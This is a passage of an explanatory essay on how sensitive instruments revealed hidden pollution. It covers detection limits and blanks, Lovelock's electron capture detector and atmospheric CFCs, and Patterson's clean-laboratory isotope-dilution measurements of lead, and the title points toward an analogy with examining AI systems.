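# How new measuring instruments revealed invisible industrial pollutants, and what comparable instruments for AI systems would require

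## What does it take to detect a pollutant that nobody can see?

Trace analysis is the branch of chemistry that measures very small proportions of a substance, such as a few molecules of an industrial gas per trillion molecules of air, or a few billionths of a gram of metal in a litre of water. At these levels a pollutant usually has no colour, smell or taste, and people can breathe or drink it for decades without noticing. To detect it, somebody needs a sensitive enough instrument and has to try it on the right sample. In the early 1950s chemists could measure pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million, but few laboratories could measure concentrations a thousand times lower, according to *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere* (Felsot, 1998), an essay by a specialist in environmental residues. By the late 1990s measurements at parts per billion were routine, and measurements at parts per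 trillion were becoming so.

In the decades between, scientists who had set out to measure something else found three industrial pollutants spread across the world. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system can also have properties that nobody notices in ordinary use. Whether outsiders can find those properties depends on their instruments.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In the late 1960s the British chemist James Lovelock wanted to know where the summer haze on the west coast of Ireland came from. He used CFCs as a marker of city air, as he explains in *Significant scientific contributions by James Lovelock*, and measured them with the electron capture detector, which he had invented in the 1950s and which is extremely sensitive to many compounds of chlorine and fluorine. Readings of one CFC tripled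 when the haze came in. On clear days, with the wind off the Atlantic, he still found a steady level of about 50 parts per trillion, as Ettre and Morris (2007) recount in *The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector*. In November 1971 he joined a research ship bound for Antarctica to find out whether the ocean air contained the gas too.

Geological dating revealed lead pollution. From the late 1940s, the American geochemist Clair Patterson worked on dating rocks, and then the Earth itself, using the lead that uranium leaves as it decays. He measured the lead with a mass spectrometer, which he later used in a clean room he designed. Patterson (1997) recalls in *Duck Soup and Lead* that he kept measuring the wrong amount of lead in tiny zircon crystals. When he looked for the reason, he found lead getting into his samples from everything around them. In the 1960s he used the same methods on seawater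 and polar snow.

The fluorinated compounds now called PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) turned up in blood during research on fluoride. In the 1960s the American researcher D. R. Taves measured fluorine in serum with an electrode that responds to fluoride. He got a higher figure when he first burned the serum to ash, according to *Metabolic Handling of Perfluorooctanoic Acid in Rats* (Ophaug and Singer, 1980), so some of the fluorine had evidently been in a form other than fluoride. *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma* (Guy, Taves and Brey, 1975) reports measurable amounts of that form in 104 of 106 people from five American cities. Tandem mass spectrometry, which sorts ions twice, later let chemists measure the compounds individually.

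### Small proportions

A part per billion is one in a thousand million, and a part per trillion is one in a million million. For gases in air, chemists count molecules, so 50 parts per trillion of a CFC means 50 CFC molecules in every million million molecules of air. For liquids and solids, they use mass, so one part per trillion in water is a billionth of a gram per litre.

Felsot calculates that a litre of water containing the insecticide DDT at one part per quadrillion, a thousandth of a part per trillion, holds more than a billion DDT molecules. The equipment of the 1990s would still routinely have missed them. Much of the difficulty comes from the other chemicals mixed in with them. To extract a pesticide from water, analysts commonly shake the water with a solvent. The solvent Felsot describes is certified as 99.9% pure, so it can contain up to 1,000 parts per million of impurities.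 If the pesticide is present at one part per billion, those impurities can be a million times more concentrated than the pesticide.

Guy and his co-workers found an average of 1.35 micromoles of organic fluorine (fluorine bound to carbon) per litre of blood plasma, or about 26 parts per billion by mass. The ordinary fluoride in the same samples made the organic fluorine hard to detect.

### Separating a mixture and sorting ions

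Gas chromatography separates the compounds in a mixture by making them travel at different speeds. The analyst vaporises the sample, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, narrow tube whose inner wall is coated with a viscous liquid. Molecules pass repeatedly between the gas and the coating. The stronger a compound's affinity for the coating, the more time it spends there and the later it reaches the end of the tube. A detector at the end turns each compound's arrival into an electrical signal, which the analyst reads as a peak on a chart.

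The time a compound takes to pass through the tube helps identify it but doesn't prove what it is, because two different compounds can take the same time. The analyst has to guess beforehand what the sample might contain, run solutions of those candidates through the tube, and compare the times.

A mass spectrometer gives stronger evidence of a substance's identity. It turns atoms or molecules into ions (charged particles), separates them by their ratio of mass to charge, and counts the ions at each ratio. In environmental work, the sample often comes straight from a gas chromatograph. A beam of electrons then breaks the molecules into charged fragments, and the chemist identifies the original molecule from the fragments' masses.

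The spectrometer was especially useful for studying lead because it could distinguish isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons and therefore different masses. Their chemistry is almost the same. Lead has four common isotopes. Uranium-238 decays very slowly into lead-206, and uranium-235 decays faster into lead-207, so the proportions of isotopes in a piece of lead depend on how much uranium it has been in contact with and for how long. Patterson used these proportions to calculate ages, and they can also help identify where lead came from. Chemists can also measure the amount of lead in a sample by adding a known quantity of one isotope and measuring how much the isotope ratio changes, a method called isotope dilution.

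### Signal, noise and the blank

Every detector's reading wavers a little even when the substance being measured is absent. This wavering is noise, and the change the substance causes is the signal. A peak no taller than the usual wavering could be signal or noise.

Selectivity is the degree to which an instrument responds to the substance sought and ignores everything else. Lovelock encountered an extreme case in the mid-1950s, before he understood what he had built. When he tried an early version of his detector on supposedly pure samples, he got dozens of large peaks, none at the time when the substance in question should have appeared. Ettre and Morris explain that the peaks came from traces of electron-absorbing impurities, to which the detector responded very strongly. Lovelock needed a general-purpose detector, so this one was useless to him and he set it aside.

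An analyst has to calibrate the instrument before a peak height can be converted into a concentration. The analyst measures a series of samples with known concentrations, plots the readings against the concentrations, and draws a line through the points. The slope of the line is how much the reading rises for each additional part per trillion. If the concentrations assigned to those samples are wrong, every later result will be wrong by the same factor, however steady the instrument is. To guard against this, a laboratory runs its procedure on a reference material, a sample whose content others have already established, and checks that the results match.

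Chemists must also account for the blank, which is the amount a method reports for a sample that contains none of the substance. It is seldom zero. Fluoride gets in from glass, reagents and the air of the room. To keep it out, Guy's group used plastic vessels, redistilled their water and fed their furnace with air from outside the building. Even so, the blank typically came to about a sixth of the organic fluorine in an average sample. They wrote that the blank, not the instruments, limited the sensitivity of their method.

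Patterson's work on polar snow shows how badly a contaminated blank can mislead. The snow held a thousand times less lead than the "pure" water in most laboratories, which other scientists were using as their baseline. With that baseline, they could have analysed snow from every century since the Romans and seen no difference between the layers, because the lead in the water would have swamped the lead in the snow.

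### The detection limit

The detection limit is the smallest amount that a method can reliably tell apart from nothing. The definition in IUPAC's entry *limit of detection* (2014), from the international body that standardises chemical terms, rests on repeated measurements of the blank. The analyst takes their average and their standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely they scatter. The usual rule is then:

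**detection limit = 3 × standard deviation of the blank ÷ slope of the calibration line**

Suppose that blank readings have a standard deviation of 2 units, and that the reading rises by 10 units for each part per trillion of the pollutant. The analyst counts a sample as a detection only if it reads at least three standard deviations, or 6 units, above the average blank. The detection limit is therefore 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 parts per trillion.

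A detector that responds twice as strongly, with no more scatter, doubles the slope and halves the detection limit to 0.3 parts per trillion. A cleaner procedure that halves the scatter of the blank has the same effect. Lovelock mostly improved the detector, while Patterson mostly improved the procedure. If dirty reagents raise the standard deviation of the blank from 2 units to 20, the same instrument has a detection limit of 6 parts per trillion, and the manufacturer's specification will not show this.

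The factor of three is a convention for limiting false alarms. *Detection Limits*, an open textbook chapter from Chemistry LibreTexts, shows that if blank readings follow the normal bell curve, a sample with nothing in it will read more than three standard deviations above the average only 0.135% of the time. The protection against misses is much weaker. If a sample contains exactly the amount at the detection limit, half its readings will fall below the limit, so "not detected" does not mean "absent". Felsot says careful analysts report only results above six standard deviations, which cuts misses to about the same rate as false alarms, and wait for ten before they give a figure for the amount. In the example above, those thresholds are 1.2 and 2 parts per trillion. Between 0.6 and 2, the chemist may have good evidence that something is there but little basis for saying how much.

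The formula also makes the limit look more exact than it is. *Going Low* (2021), a tutorial in the chromatography trade magazine LCGC, advises reporting the limit to only one digit, because a signal three times the size of the noise is uncertain by about a third. The formula also leaves out error in the calibration line. Instruments now produce so little noise that mistakes in preparing the known samples can matter more.

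A detection limit depends on both the method and the kind of sample. Felsot gives made-up but realistic results for seven portions of distilled water, each with the same tiny dose of DDT, and for seven portions of natural water. The distilled water results have a standard deviation of 0.34 parts per trillion, and tripling that gives a detection limit of about 1 part per trillion. In natural water, where unknown organic compounds interfere, the same calculation gives about 4.4. A laboratory that advertises the lower limit may be unable to reach it when testing river water.

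A laboratory's reporting limit affects how widespread a pollutant seems to be. When laboratories reported the weedkiller atrazine only above one part per billion, they found it in 1–2% of the wells sampled in the American Midwest. With a reporting limit of 0.003 parts per billion, the share rose to 46%. Felsot thinks such pesticides had probably been reaching groundwater since soon after their first use.

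### Presence, source and harm

Atrazine did not exceed the drinking-water standard of 3 parts per billion in any of those wells. The 46% figure measures its presence, not its danger. CDC's *Interpretation of the Data*, guidance from the American public-health agency on chemicals in blood and urine, says that finding a chemical in a person's blood does not by itself mean that the chemical causes disease, and that the level does not show where the chemical came from. Presence, source and harm therefore each need their own evidence.

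Once a pollutant has been detected, how hard it is to trace to a source depends on the substance. Lovelock (1971) noted in *Atmospheric Fluorine Compounds as Indicators of Air Movements* that gaseous fluorine compounds were thought not to occur naturally in the atmosphere. On that assumption, any amount of CFCs pointed to industry, though not to a particular factory or country. Lead is harder to trace because rocks contain it and rivers have always carried some to the sea, but its isotopes can help identify the source. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, Patterson and a colleague collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California, and its mix of lead isotopes matched that in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south. It also matched gasoline from San Diego and differed from the lead in prehistoric sediments off the coast.

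The evidence that the organic fluorine in blood came from commercial products was more circumstantial. The main compounds that Guy's group isolated had a structure consistent with chemicals in wide commercial use, such as water and oil repellents for fabrics. The amounts were unrelated to the fluoride in the local water, and earlier work had found little or none in the blood of other animals. It was reasonable to infer a commercial source from this, but the fractions containing the identified compounds accounted for only about a third of the organic fluorine in the original plasma. Nobody could say what the rest was or where it came from.

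Showing that a pollutant is harmful is a further step, and no detector measures harm. Lovelock's readings showed that CFCs were accumulating in the air, but this became alarming only with a separate theory about what chlorine does in the stratosphere. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is a poison, so the dispute over lead was about whether the amounts in ordinary people were enough to matter. Guy and his colleagues searched three databases for studies of how the body handles the fluorinated compounds and whether they are toxic. They found none, which surprised them because industry used the compounds so widely. They did note that other chemicals are usually not toxic at similar concentrations in blood.

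Felsot argues that the public should find very low concentrations more reassuring. He calculates that a child weighing 10 kilograms would have to drink 500 litres a day of water containing 10 parts per trillion of DDT to exceed the dose that the American regulator considered free of appreciable risk. The arithmetic is right, and it is a fair answer to anyone who treats each new detection as an emergency. But it depends on a known tolerable dose, which the regulator had already worked out for DDT. No such figure existed for the compounds in the 1975 plasma samples, so their low concentration could not show that they were safe.

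## How did the electron capture detector find chlorofluorocarbons throughout the atmosphere?

An electron capture detector is a small chamber that holds two electrodes and a piece of radioactive foil. A stream of gas, usually nitrogen, carries the sample into it from a gas chromatograph. It works like this:

1. The foil emits fast electrons. They strike nitrogen molecules in the chamber and knock more electrons loose.
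2. A voltage between the electrodes draws the free electrons to the positive one. As long as the nitrogen is clean, they produce a small, steady current, called the standing current.
3. A compound arrives from the chromatograph. If its molecules attract electrons strongly, as many molecules containing chlorine do, they capture some of the free ones.
4. A molecule that has captured an electron is many thousands of times heavier than the electron was. It drifts slowly, and it usually meets a positive ion and loses its charge before it gets to the electrode.
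5. Fewer electrons arrive, so the current falls. The recorder draws the fall as a peak.

The electron capture detector measures how much a compound reduces a current, whereas other ionisation detectors measure the current a compound produces. Common hydrocarbons hardly reduce the current, according to LCGC North America's *Selectivity and Sensitivity* (2022). In 1960, Lovelock and S. R. Lipsky, a professor at Yale, published charts that showed the difference, using the same eight compounds in an older type of detector and the new one. A hydrocarbon, a fluorinated benzene and a benzene with one chlorine atom gave the stronger signals in the older detector, while benzenes with two or three chlorine atoms gave strong signals in the new one.

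The early record of CFCs in the air consists mostly of readings of CFC-11, the gas that Lovelock measured in Ireland. The detector is especially sensitive to CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms, and less sensitive to CFC-12, which has two. Industry made more CFC-12, and clean air contained 1.65 to 1.8 times as much of it as of CFC-11, but chemists found it harder to measure. When the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) reviewed the evidence for the US government, it had many hundreds of readings of CFC-11 from the lower atmosphere and only a few of CFC-12.

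### Four stages of invention

Ettre and Morris divide Lovelock's invention of the electron capture detector into four stages, and he was trying to build one only in the last.

Around 1948 he worked at a British research unit on the common cold, testing the belief that cold draughts cause colds. No existing instrument could measure air movements as slight as those in a closed room, so he built one using radium paint scraped from the gauges of a wartime military aircraft. The radium produced a slow flow of positive ions that the faintest draught would disturb. The instrument worked, but cigarette smoke and very small amounts of halocarbons (carbon compounds containing chlorine, fluorine or another halogen) also disturbed it. He didn't know why, nobody else was interested, and he didn't investigate further.

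By the mid-1950s Lovelock was at the National Institute for Medical Research in London and needed to analyse the fats in cell membranes. A. J. P. Martin, who was developing gas chromatography in a nearby laboratory, suggested that he invent a more sensitive detector. Lovelock tried to copy a new design from Shell's laboratories, where chemists used hydrogen or helium to carry the sample. The institute considered hydrogen unsafe and helium too expensive, so he used nitrogen and got poor results. He remembered that the draught meter had been very sensitive to the voltage, and turned the voltage down. The detector then produced the baffling peaks from impurities that led him to shelve it.

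One sample from this period was dissolved in carbon tetrachloride, which chemists regarded as an unreactive solvent. When Lovelock injected it, the detector's current fell to zero and stayed there for weeks, whatever he tried. He understood only much later that carbon tetrachloride is one of the strongest electron absorbers known. Some of its vapour had soaked into a rubber seal in his home-made apparatus and was slowly leaking back out, absorbing so many electrons that no current was left for measuring samples. Modern detectors still need extremely pure gas and clean surroundings to avoid this kind of contamination.

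The third stage began when the institute's store ran out of nitrogen. Lovelock used argon instead, at a high voltage, and got large peaks on a quiet baseline. Radiation gives argon atoms extra energy, which ionizes other molecules when the atoms collide with them. The resulting argon detector responded to nearly everything, as he had wanted. A British company was selling it by 1958, and it led to his invitation to Yale.

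At Yale, Lovelock finally had time to return to the electron-absorbing effect. He and Lipsky turned it into a working detector, with an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories helping on the electrical system, and published their paper in January 1960. Ettre and Morris point out that Lovelock and Lipsky never mentioned the detector's special sensitivity to certain kinds of compound in the text, although their charts show it. They proposed using the detector to identify classes of compounds by raising the voltage until each peak disappeared. Researchers later used it to find traces of pollution, beginning with pesticide residues in 1961.

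### Ireland and the *Shackleton*

Accounts differ on when Lovelock first measured CFC-11 in Ireland. Ettre and Morris say that he noticed the haze in the summer of 1966 and brought a portable gas chromatograph the next year. Rowland's *Methane and Chlorocarbons in the Earth's Atmosphere* (1985) and *A Mystery Solved*, a science textbook chapter from the Lawrence Hall of Science, both date the discovery to 1970. The later date fits better with Lovelock's first paper on the subject, published in 1971.

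Readings were high in haze because the wind was then bringing polluted air from continental Europe. The 50 parts per trillion on clear days was harder to explain. Most pollutants break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so air that had just crossed the Atlantic should have been nearly free of them. Measurements from one coast could not show whether the gas had survived the crossing from North America or was present everywhere.

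Lovelock used the detector to measure CFCs in the air on the RRS *Shackleton*'s voyage from England to Antarctica. He recorded his samples and measurements in a notebook that is now in the Science Museum Group's collection. The results, published in *Nature* in 1973, showed CFCs in both hemispheres, according to the catalogue entry, *James Lovelock's notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage*. The American chemist F. Sherwood Rowland, whose Nobel Prize-winning work began with these measurements, recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) that every air sample tested on the voyage contained CFC-11. In the same lecture, he used Lovelock's data to put the northern hemisphere's level in 1971 at about 70 parts per trillion.

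The southern readings were more informative because they were evidence that CFC-11 persists in the atmosphere. About 95% of CFC-11 emissions came from the northern hemisphere, and later work showed that a molecule takes about 15 months on average to move from one hemisphere to the other. If rain or sunlight had removed the gas within weeks, hardly any would have reached the far south.

### Comparing the air with the factories

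A concentration can be turned into a tonnage, because the size of the atmosphere is known. It contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules, about 6 × 10²³), and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams. If the level on the Irish coast held everywhere, the total was:

**50 × 10⁻¹² × 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles × 137 grams per mole ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² grams, or 1.2 million tonnes**

Each part per trillion thus stands for about 25,000 tonnes.

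The Federal Task Force tabulated world production of CFC-11 for each year from 1958. Its figures add up to about 1.34 million tonnes by the end of 1970 and 1.58 million by the end of 1971. Based on the Irish reading, the air held about nine-tenths of all the CFC-11 that had been made by the end of 1970.

The voyage data give a similar answer. A level of 70 parts per trillion across the whole globe would amount to 1.7 million tonnes, more than industry had made, but the southern hemisphere held less than the northern. In 1974 researchers measured 60 to 80 parts per trillion at southern sites and about 100 in the north. If the ratio was the same in 1971, the global average was 56 to 63 parts per trillion, or 1.4 to 1.55 million tonnes. That is 87% to 98% of production through 1971.

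These percentages are less exact than they look. In 1975 laboratories still had no common standard for calibrating CFC-11 readings, so their absolute values were uncertain. The production figures were also rough. The yearly figures omit everything made before 1958, and the total for the Western world appears to exclude the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Ray McCarthy, the chemist who ran the CFC laboratory at Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, estimated a total about 12% higher than the table's through 1973. Some of the gas produced was also still sealed inside equipment. *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, an article in *Perfumer & Flavorist*, a trade magazine for an industry that used CFCs in its sprays, describes the measured levels as comparable to but lower than the estimated total release.

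Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence against a slow removal process, because most of the gas was too young for such a process to have removed much of it. World production of CFC-11 was growing by about 20% a year, and factories had made more than half of the 1971 total since the beginning of 1968. The table below gives the share that would still be in the air under steady growth at that rate, assuming for simplicity that users released the gas as soon as factories made it.

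| Average lifetime of a molecule | Share of all CFC-11 still in the air |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 15% |
| 10 years | about 64% |
| 50 years | about 90% |
| no removal at all | 100% |

With errors of 10% or 20% on each side, the comparison rules out a lifetime of one year and makes ten years unlikely, but it can't distinguish fifty years from no removal at all. The match therefore showed that nothing in the lower atmosphere was destroying CFC-11 quickly, but something could still have been destroying it slowly elsewhere. By 1995, with better data on both emissions and concentrations, the best estimates of average lifetime were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12.

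### What Rowland heard in January 1972

Lovelock and McCarthy had already made such a comparison. According to Lawrence Hall of Science, they met in 1971, and Lovelock asked McCarthy how many tons of CFCs had escaped into the air since manufacture began. McCarthy's figure was about the same as Lovelock's estimate of the amount in the air, which surprised both men. Rowland heard the story a few months later, during a coffee break at a scientific meeting.

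The meeting was a workshop for chemists and meteorologists in Florida in January 1972, according to *Research Profile*, Bonolis's biographical essay on Rowland. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* also says that Rowland learned there that the air held about as much CFC as industry had produced. But the *Shackleton* had left on its six-month voyage only in November 1971, so the full set of shipboard data did not yet exist. Both *Research Profile* and Rowland's Nobel lecture describe the voyage alongside the comparison with production, so readers could easily assume that he heard about both at once.

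Judging by the dates, the claim that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air probably came from the Irish measurements and a global estimate that Lovelock had extrapolated from them, though this isn't stated outright in any account. Early readings from the ship may also have reached Florida, since Rowland dates the shipboard data to 1971, but the Irish measurements are enough to explain the claim. If the meeting with McCarthy took place before the ship sailed, the claim was at first a bold extrapolation from readings on a single coast, which the voyage later confirmed.

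Rowland remembered hearing the gas proposed as a tracer, because it was so inert that meteorologists could use it to follow the movement of air. He doubted it could stay inert for ever. In 1973 he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive tracers since 1956, to let him study what eventually happened to it. The commission agreed, provided he took some of the money from his existing research on radioactivity.

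### "No conceivable hazard"

In the 1973 paper on the voyage, Lovelock wrote that the presence of the compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". If he meant the danger of breathing them, this was reasonable. CFCs, which had replaced poisonous, flammable or explosive refrigerants, were non-toxic and seemed to react with nothing, and the air held only tens of parts per trillion. But he had measured how much of the gas there was and where, not what became of it, and "conceivable" covered possibilities that nobody had yet examined. A year later Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that the gases are inert enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where they break up and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

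At first, Lovelock thought that Rowland, who was campaigning for a ban, was going too far, and he called for "a bit of British caution", according to the New Statesman (2012). In his autobiography, he called his remark about hazard a "gratuitous blunder", as quoted in SourceWatch's *James Lovelock*, a page on a campaigning wiki that is critical of him. In a summary of his scientific work, he describes the voyage data as crucial to the ozone hypothesis.

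He also says there that in 1974 he made the first measurements of CFCs in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and found that they declined there as the theory required. This was weak evidence on its own, because his aircraft had barely entered the lower stratosphere. American government researchers took samples from high-altitude aircraft in 1973 and 1974 and compared CFC-11 with sulphur hexafluoride, an even more stable industrial gas. The ratio of CFC-11 to sulphur hexafluoride generally fell with height. This could have been because sunlight was breaking down the CFC-11, or because the sulphur hexafluoride had been in the air longer and had more time to spread upwards. In 1975 two groups used balloons to send up evacuated containers and collect air samples, and the amounts of CFC-11 in the samples closely matched the profile Rowland and Molina had calculated the year before.

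### From single readings to monitoring

A single survey can show that a gas is present everywhere, but to learn whether it is building up, and how fast, scientists have to repeat the measurement for years at places far from any source. City air is of little use because it contains high local concentrations and makes up only a tiny fraction of the atmosphere.

In 1977 Rowland's group began collecting air in two-litre steel canisters. They pumped the canisters empty in California. Students then carried them as luggage on commercial flights to places between northern Alaska and southern Chile, opened them to let in air, and brought them back for analysis. The method needed no other equipment in the field, and the canisters had few moving parts that could contaminate the sample. By 1979 CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere had risen from about 70 to 170 parts per trillion, and by 1987 it had reached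 250.

The canisters gave occasional measurements. For a continuous record, the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment measured CFC-11 several times a day at four fixed stations. Lovelock had set up what he describes as the first monitoring station for halocarbons, at Adrigole in southern Ireland, between 1977 and 1980. He also made the first calibration of the instruments for the network that grew out of that station.

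Nobody could later fill in the record for earlier years. Rowland wrote in 1985 that he would have liked air from 1960 or even 1970, but his group had found none collected at a remote site and stored without contamination. A record of a pollutant in the air can begin only when somebody starts to measure it or keep clean samples.

The successor network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, continuously measures some 40 gases at 13 stations, according to *In Brief*, an undated summary from a fluorocarbon industry body. Such a network can also reveal unreported emissions, by working backwards from the measured concentrations to the amount emitted. If CFC-11 molecules last 50 years on average, about 2% of them break down each year. With no new emissions, a level of 250 parts per trillion would fall by about 5 in the first year. If the stations recorded a fall of only 3, nearly 50,000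 tonnes of new emissions would be needed to account for the other 2 parts per trillion.

This kind of accounting matters because the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, limits what countries may produce. *In Brief* reports that its member countries took up an "urgent response to CFC-11 emissions" and asked for an investigation of the sources. Possible sources were new production and use, and "banks", the CFC-11 that remains in existing products and can leak out for years. A global total cannot distinguish new production from leaking banks, because the molecules are identical, and it doesn't show which country they came from. To locate a source, scientists need stations close enough to detect a rise when the wind blows from it, as Lovelock did when the haze came in. The network's stations include Mace Head in Ireland and several in China, South Korea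 and Japan.

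## How did ultra-clean analysis show that industrial lead was everywhere?

Clair Patterson's first project as a graduate student in Chicago was to measure the lead in zircons, crystals about the size of a pinhead. A zircon takes in uranium but almost no lead when it forms, so the lead that later builds up inside it gives the crystal's age. Patterson's adviser, Harrison Brown, meant the zircons as practice for measuring the lead in an iron meteorite. Iron meteorites contain hardly any uranium, so their lead still has the mix of isotopes it had when the solar system formed. Once Patterson knew that starting mix, he could calculate the age of the Earth from how much the Earth's lead differed from it.

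The zircons came from a granite whose age geologists already knew. Another student, George Tilton, measured their uranium, so the two could calculate how much lead the zircons should contain, but Patterson kept finding more. Brown had expected the hard part to be working with amounts a thousand times smaller than anyone had used before. Patterson told an interviewer in 1995 that this took him only a year or so, while tracing the stray lead took many years. He noticed the stray lead because he knew how much to expect. A chemist measuring lead in a leaf or a fish had no expected amount to compare with and could easily take the extra lead for part of the sample.

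To find the sources of contamination, Patterson had to analyse everything that might have touched the crystals, and each analysis picked up stray lead. He used simultaneous equations to separate this stray lead from the lead he was trying to measure. The work began in 1948 in a very dusty room in one of the oldest buildings on the campus, Tilton recalls in the biographical memoir *Clair Cameron Patterson*. Patterson got the blank, the amount of lead added by the analysis itself, down to about 0.1 micrograms (millionths of a gram). This was impressive at the time, but by the late 1990s a typical sample contained only about that much lead.

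Patterson followed Brown to Caltech in 1952 and built a much cleaner laboratory there. In 1953 he extracted lead from the Canyon Diablo meteorite and calculated that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old, a figure he later refined to 4.55 billion. Until then geologists had commonly quoted 3.3 billion.

### Keeping lead out of the samples

Patterson says that nobody else had a clean laboratory and that he had to make one for his work on zircons. A doctoral thesis from his group, *Ancient Arctic Ice Does Not Contain Large Excesses of Natural Lead* (Ng, 1982), describes the mature clean-laboratory routine. It gives amounts of lead in nanograms (thousandths of a microgram) and picograms (thousandths of a nanogram).

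Pumps kept the laboratory filled with filtered air at slightly raised pressure, so dusty air could not leak in. The freezer opened into the clean room, but its motor stood in the corridor outside. The purified water contained less than one picogram of lead per gram. Patterson did not trust commercial chemicals and redistilled them himself.

New plastic was also contaminated, so the chemists soaked the polyethylene sheets and bags that would touch the ice in warm nitric acid for a day, then in two weaker, purer acid baths for four more days, and rinsed them three times in pure water. They used a fresh sheet and bag for every sample.

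People were a serious source of lead. Patterson compared them to Pigpen, the boy in the Charlie Brown comic strip who sheds dirt wherever he goes, and said that the lead from one person's hair would contaminate the whole laboratory. Ng and a second operator wore clean gowns and caps under acid-washed plastic bags, which had slits for the arms and an opening for the face. They also wore two layers of gloves and threw away an outer glove as soon as it touched anything except ice.

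Some lead still got in, so the group measured how much. They froze pure water into artificial ice cores and cut them the same way as real ones. Any extra lead had to come from the cutting and handling, which added about 250 picograms to a 150-gram sample.

### Isotope dilution

Even in a clean laboratory, a chemist loses some lead at every step of purifying a sample. Isotope dilution prevents these losses from distorting the measurement. The chemist adds a tracer, which is a known amount of lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, and lets it mix thoroughly with the lead in the sample. Any later loss removes sample lead and tracer lead in the same proportion, so the isotope ratio stays the same.

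Suppose the sample contains Nx atoms of lead. A fraction Ax of them are lead-208 and a fraction Bx are lead-206. The tracer contains Ns atoms, with fractions As and Bs. The mass spectrometer measures R, the ratio of lead-208 to lead-206 in the mixture:

**R = (Nx Ax + Ns As) ÷ (Nx Bx + Ns Bs)**

Multiplying both sides by the second bracket and collecting the terms that contain Nx gives:

**Nx = Ns × (As − R Bs) ÷ (R Bx − Ax)**

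For a tracer of pure lead-206, As is 0 and Bs is 1. Take natural lead to be 52.4% lead-208 and 24.1% lead-206, and suppose the spectrometer finds equal numbers of the two isotopes, so that R is 1:

**Nx = Ns × (0 − 1) ÷ (0.241 − 0.524) ≈ 3.5 Ns**

The sample therefore held about three and a half times as many lead atoms as the tracer. The same formula applies to Ng's tracer, which was almost pure lead-208. Later laboratories used lead-205, as Rosman and Chisholm (1996) explain in *Lead isotopes and pollution history*. Lead-205 does not occur in nature, so chemists can measure the amount of lead and its natural isotope mix in a single run.

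The method measures all the lead that has mixed with the tracer, including lead from the bottle. If a piece of ice contains 1 nanogram of lead and the procedure adds 50, the result is 51 nanograms. A chemist who does not know about this added lead, called the blank, will report 51 times the true amount. Subtracting the average blank helps only if the blank hardly varies. If its standard deviation is 5 nanograms, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a detection limit of 15 nanograms, so the 1 nanogram in the ice is undetectable. To detect it, the chemist would have to keep the standard deviation below about a third of a nanogram, or 0.7% of the blank.

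A chemist can either use more ice or reduce the blank. Rosman and Chisholm give figures for three generations of polar work, and dividing the blank by the amount of ice shows how much false lead each kilogram appeared to contain before any correction:

| Work | Ice in one sample | Blank | False lead per kilogram of ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 1969 | 19 or 50 kg | about 100 nanograms | 2 to 5 nanograms |
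| Published 1981 | 100 to 200 g | 160 picograms | 0.8 to 1.6 nanograms |
| Mid-1990s | 1 to 50 g | about 0.5 picograms | 0.01 to 0.5 nanograms |

Between 1969 and 1981 the blank fell about 600-fold, but the samples also became much smaller, so the false lead per kilogram of sample fell only a few-fold. The smaller samples were still a great advantage because they let chemists analyse a single core layer by layer.

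### Lead at the surface of the sea

After dating the Earth, Patterson wanted to know how the continents had evolved, so he studied the lead in ocean sediments. Brown persuaded a group of oil companies to pay for this by arguing that lead isotopes could help them identify the rocks they drilled through, though Patterson says the work had nothing to do with oil.

In 1962 Clair Patterson and Tsaihwa Chow compared the lead settling on the sea floor with the lead that people were using. They calculated that people dispersed about 80 times as much lead each year as settled in the sediments. Many of their data were scarce or imprecise, and they called the result provisional.

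In 1963 Mitsunobu Tatsumoto and Patterson reported that deep seawater contained 3 to 10 times less lead than surface water. Most elements, such as barium, show the opposite pattern. The surplus at the surface made sense if the lead had arrived recently from the air, because the deep ocean mixes slowly. Snow that the two men collected on Mount Lassen also suggested an airborne source. Caltech reports that the snow's lead contamination was 10 to 100 times worse than the sea's.

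Rosman and Chisholm say that contamination had made the early seawater figures far off, although the conclusions were correct. This is possible because contamination that adds about the same amount of lead to every sample reduces the ratio between samples without reversing it. If the true values were 10 at the surface and 1 in deep water, and each bottle added 3, the chemist would measure 13 and 4. The chemist would still find more lead at the surface, but about three times as much instead of ten.

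### Greenland ice

Snow that falls on the interior of Greenland piles up in yearly layers and traps particles from the air. The first attempt to measure lead in these layers went badly. Murozumi and Patterson, in *Concentration of Common Lead in Greenland Snow*, reported on seven 100-gallon samples from Camp Century, an American base in the north-west. Two samples of 1964 snow contained 700 and 2,500 nanograms of lead per kilogram. (A nanogram per kilogram equals a picogram per gram, or one part per trillion.) The team had towed the sample with the higher reading back behind a petrol-driven vehicle, in exhaust that released about a million times as much lead as the snow contained. They had reached the other site on foot. They also suspected that the plastic drums in which they melted the snow had contaminated the samples.

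For the next series, the researchers cut blocks of ice from the walls of long sloping shafts. They wore plastic suits, used acid-cleaned steel tools and sealed each block in a drum within moments. Murozumi, Chow and Patterson explain in *The Possibility of Measuring Variations in the Intensity of Worldwide Lead Smelting* that lorries had carried the drums and bottles from the factory through traffic, which coated them with thousands of micrograms of lead. Even after careful cleaning, the containers added about 50 nanograms of lead to each 50-litre sample, and the analysis added about 100 more.

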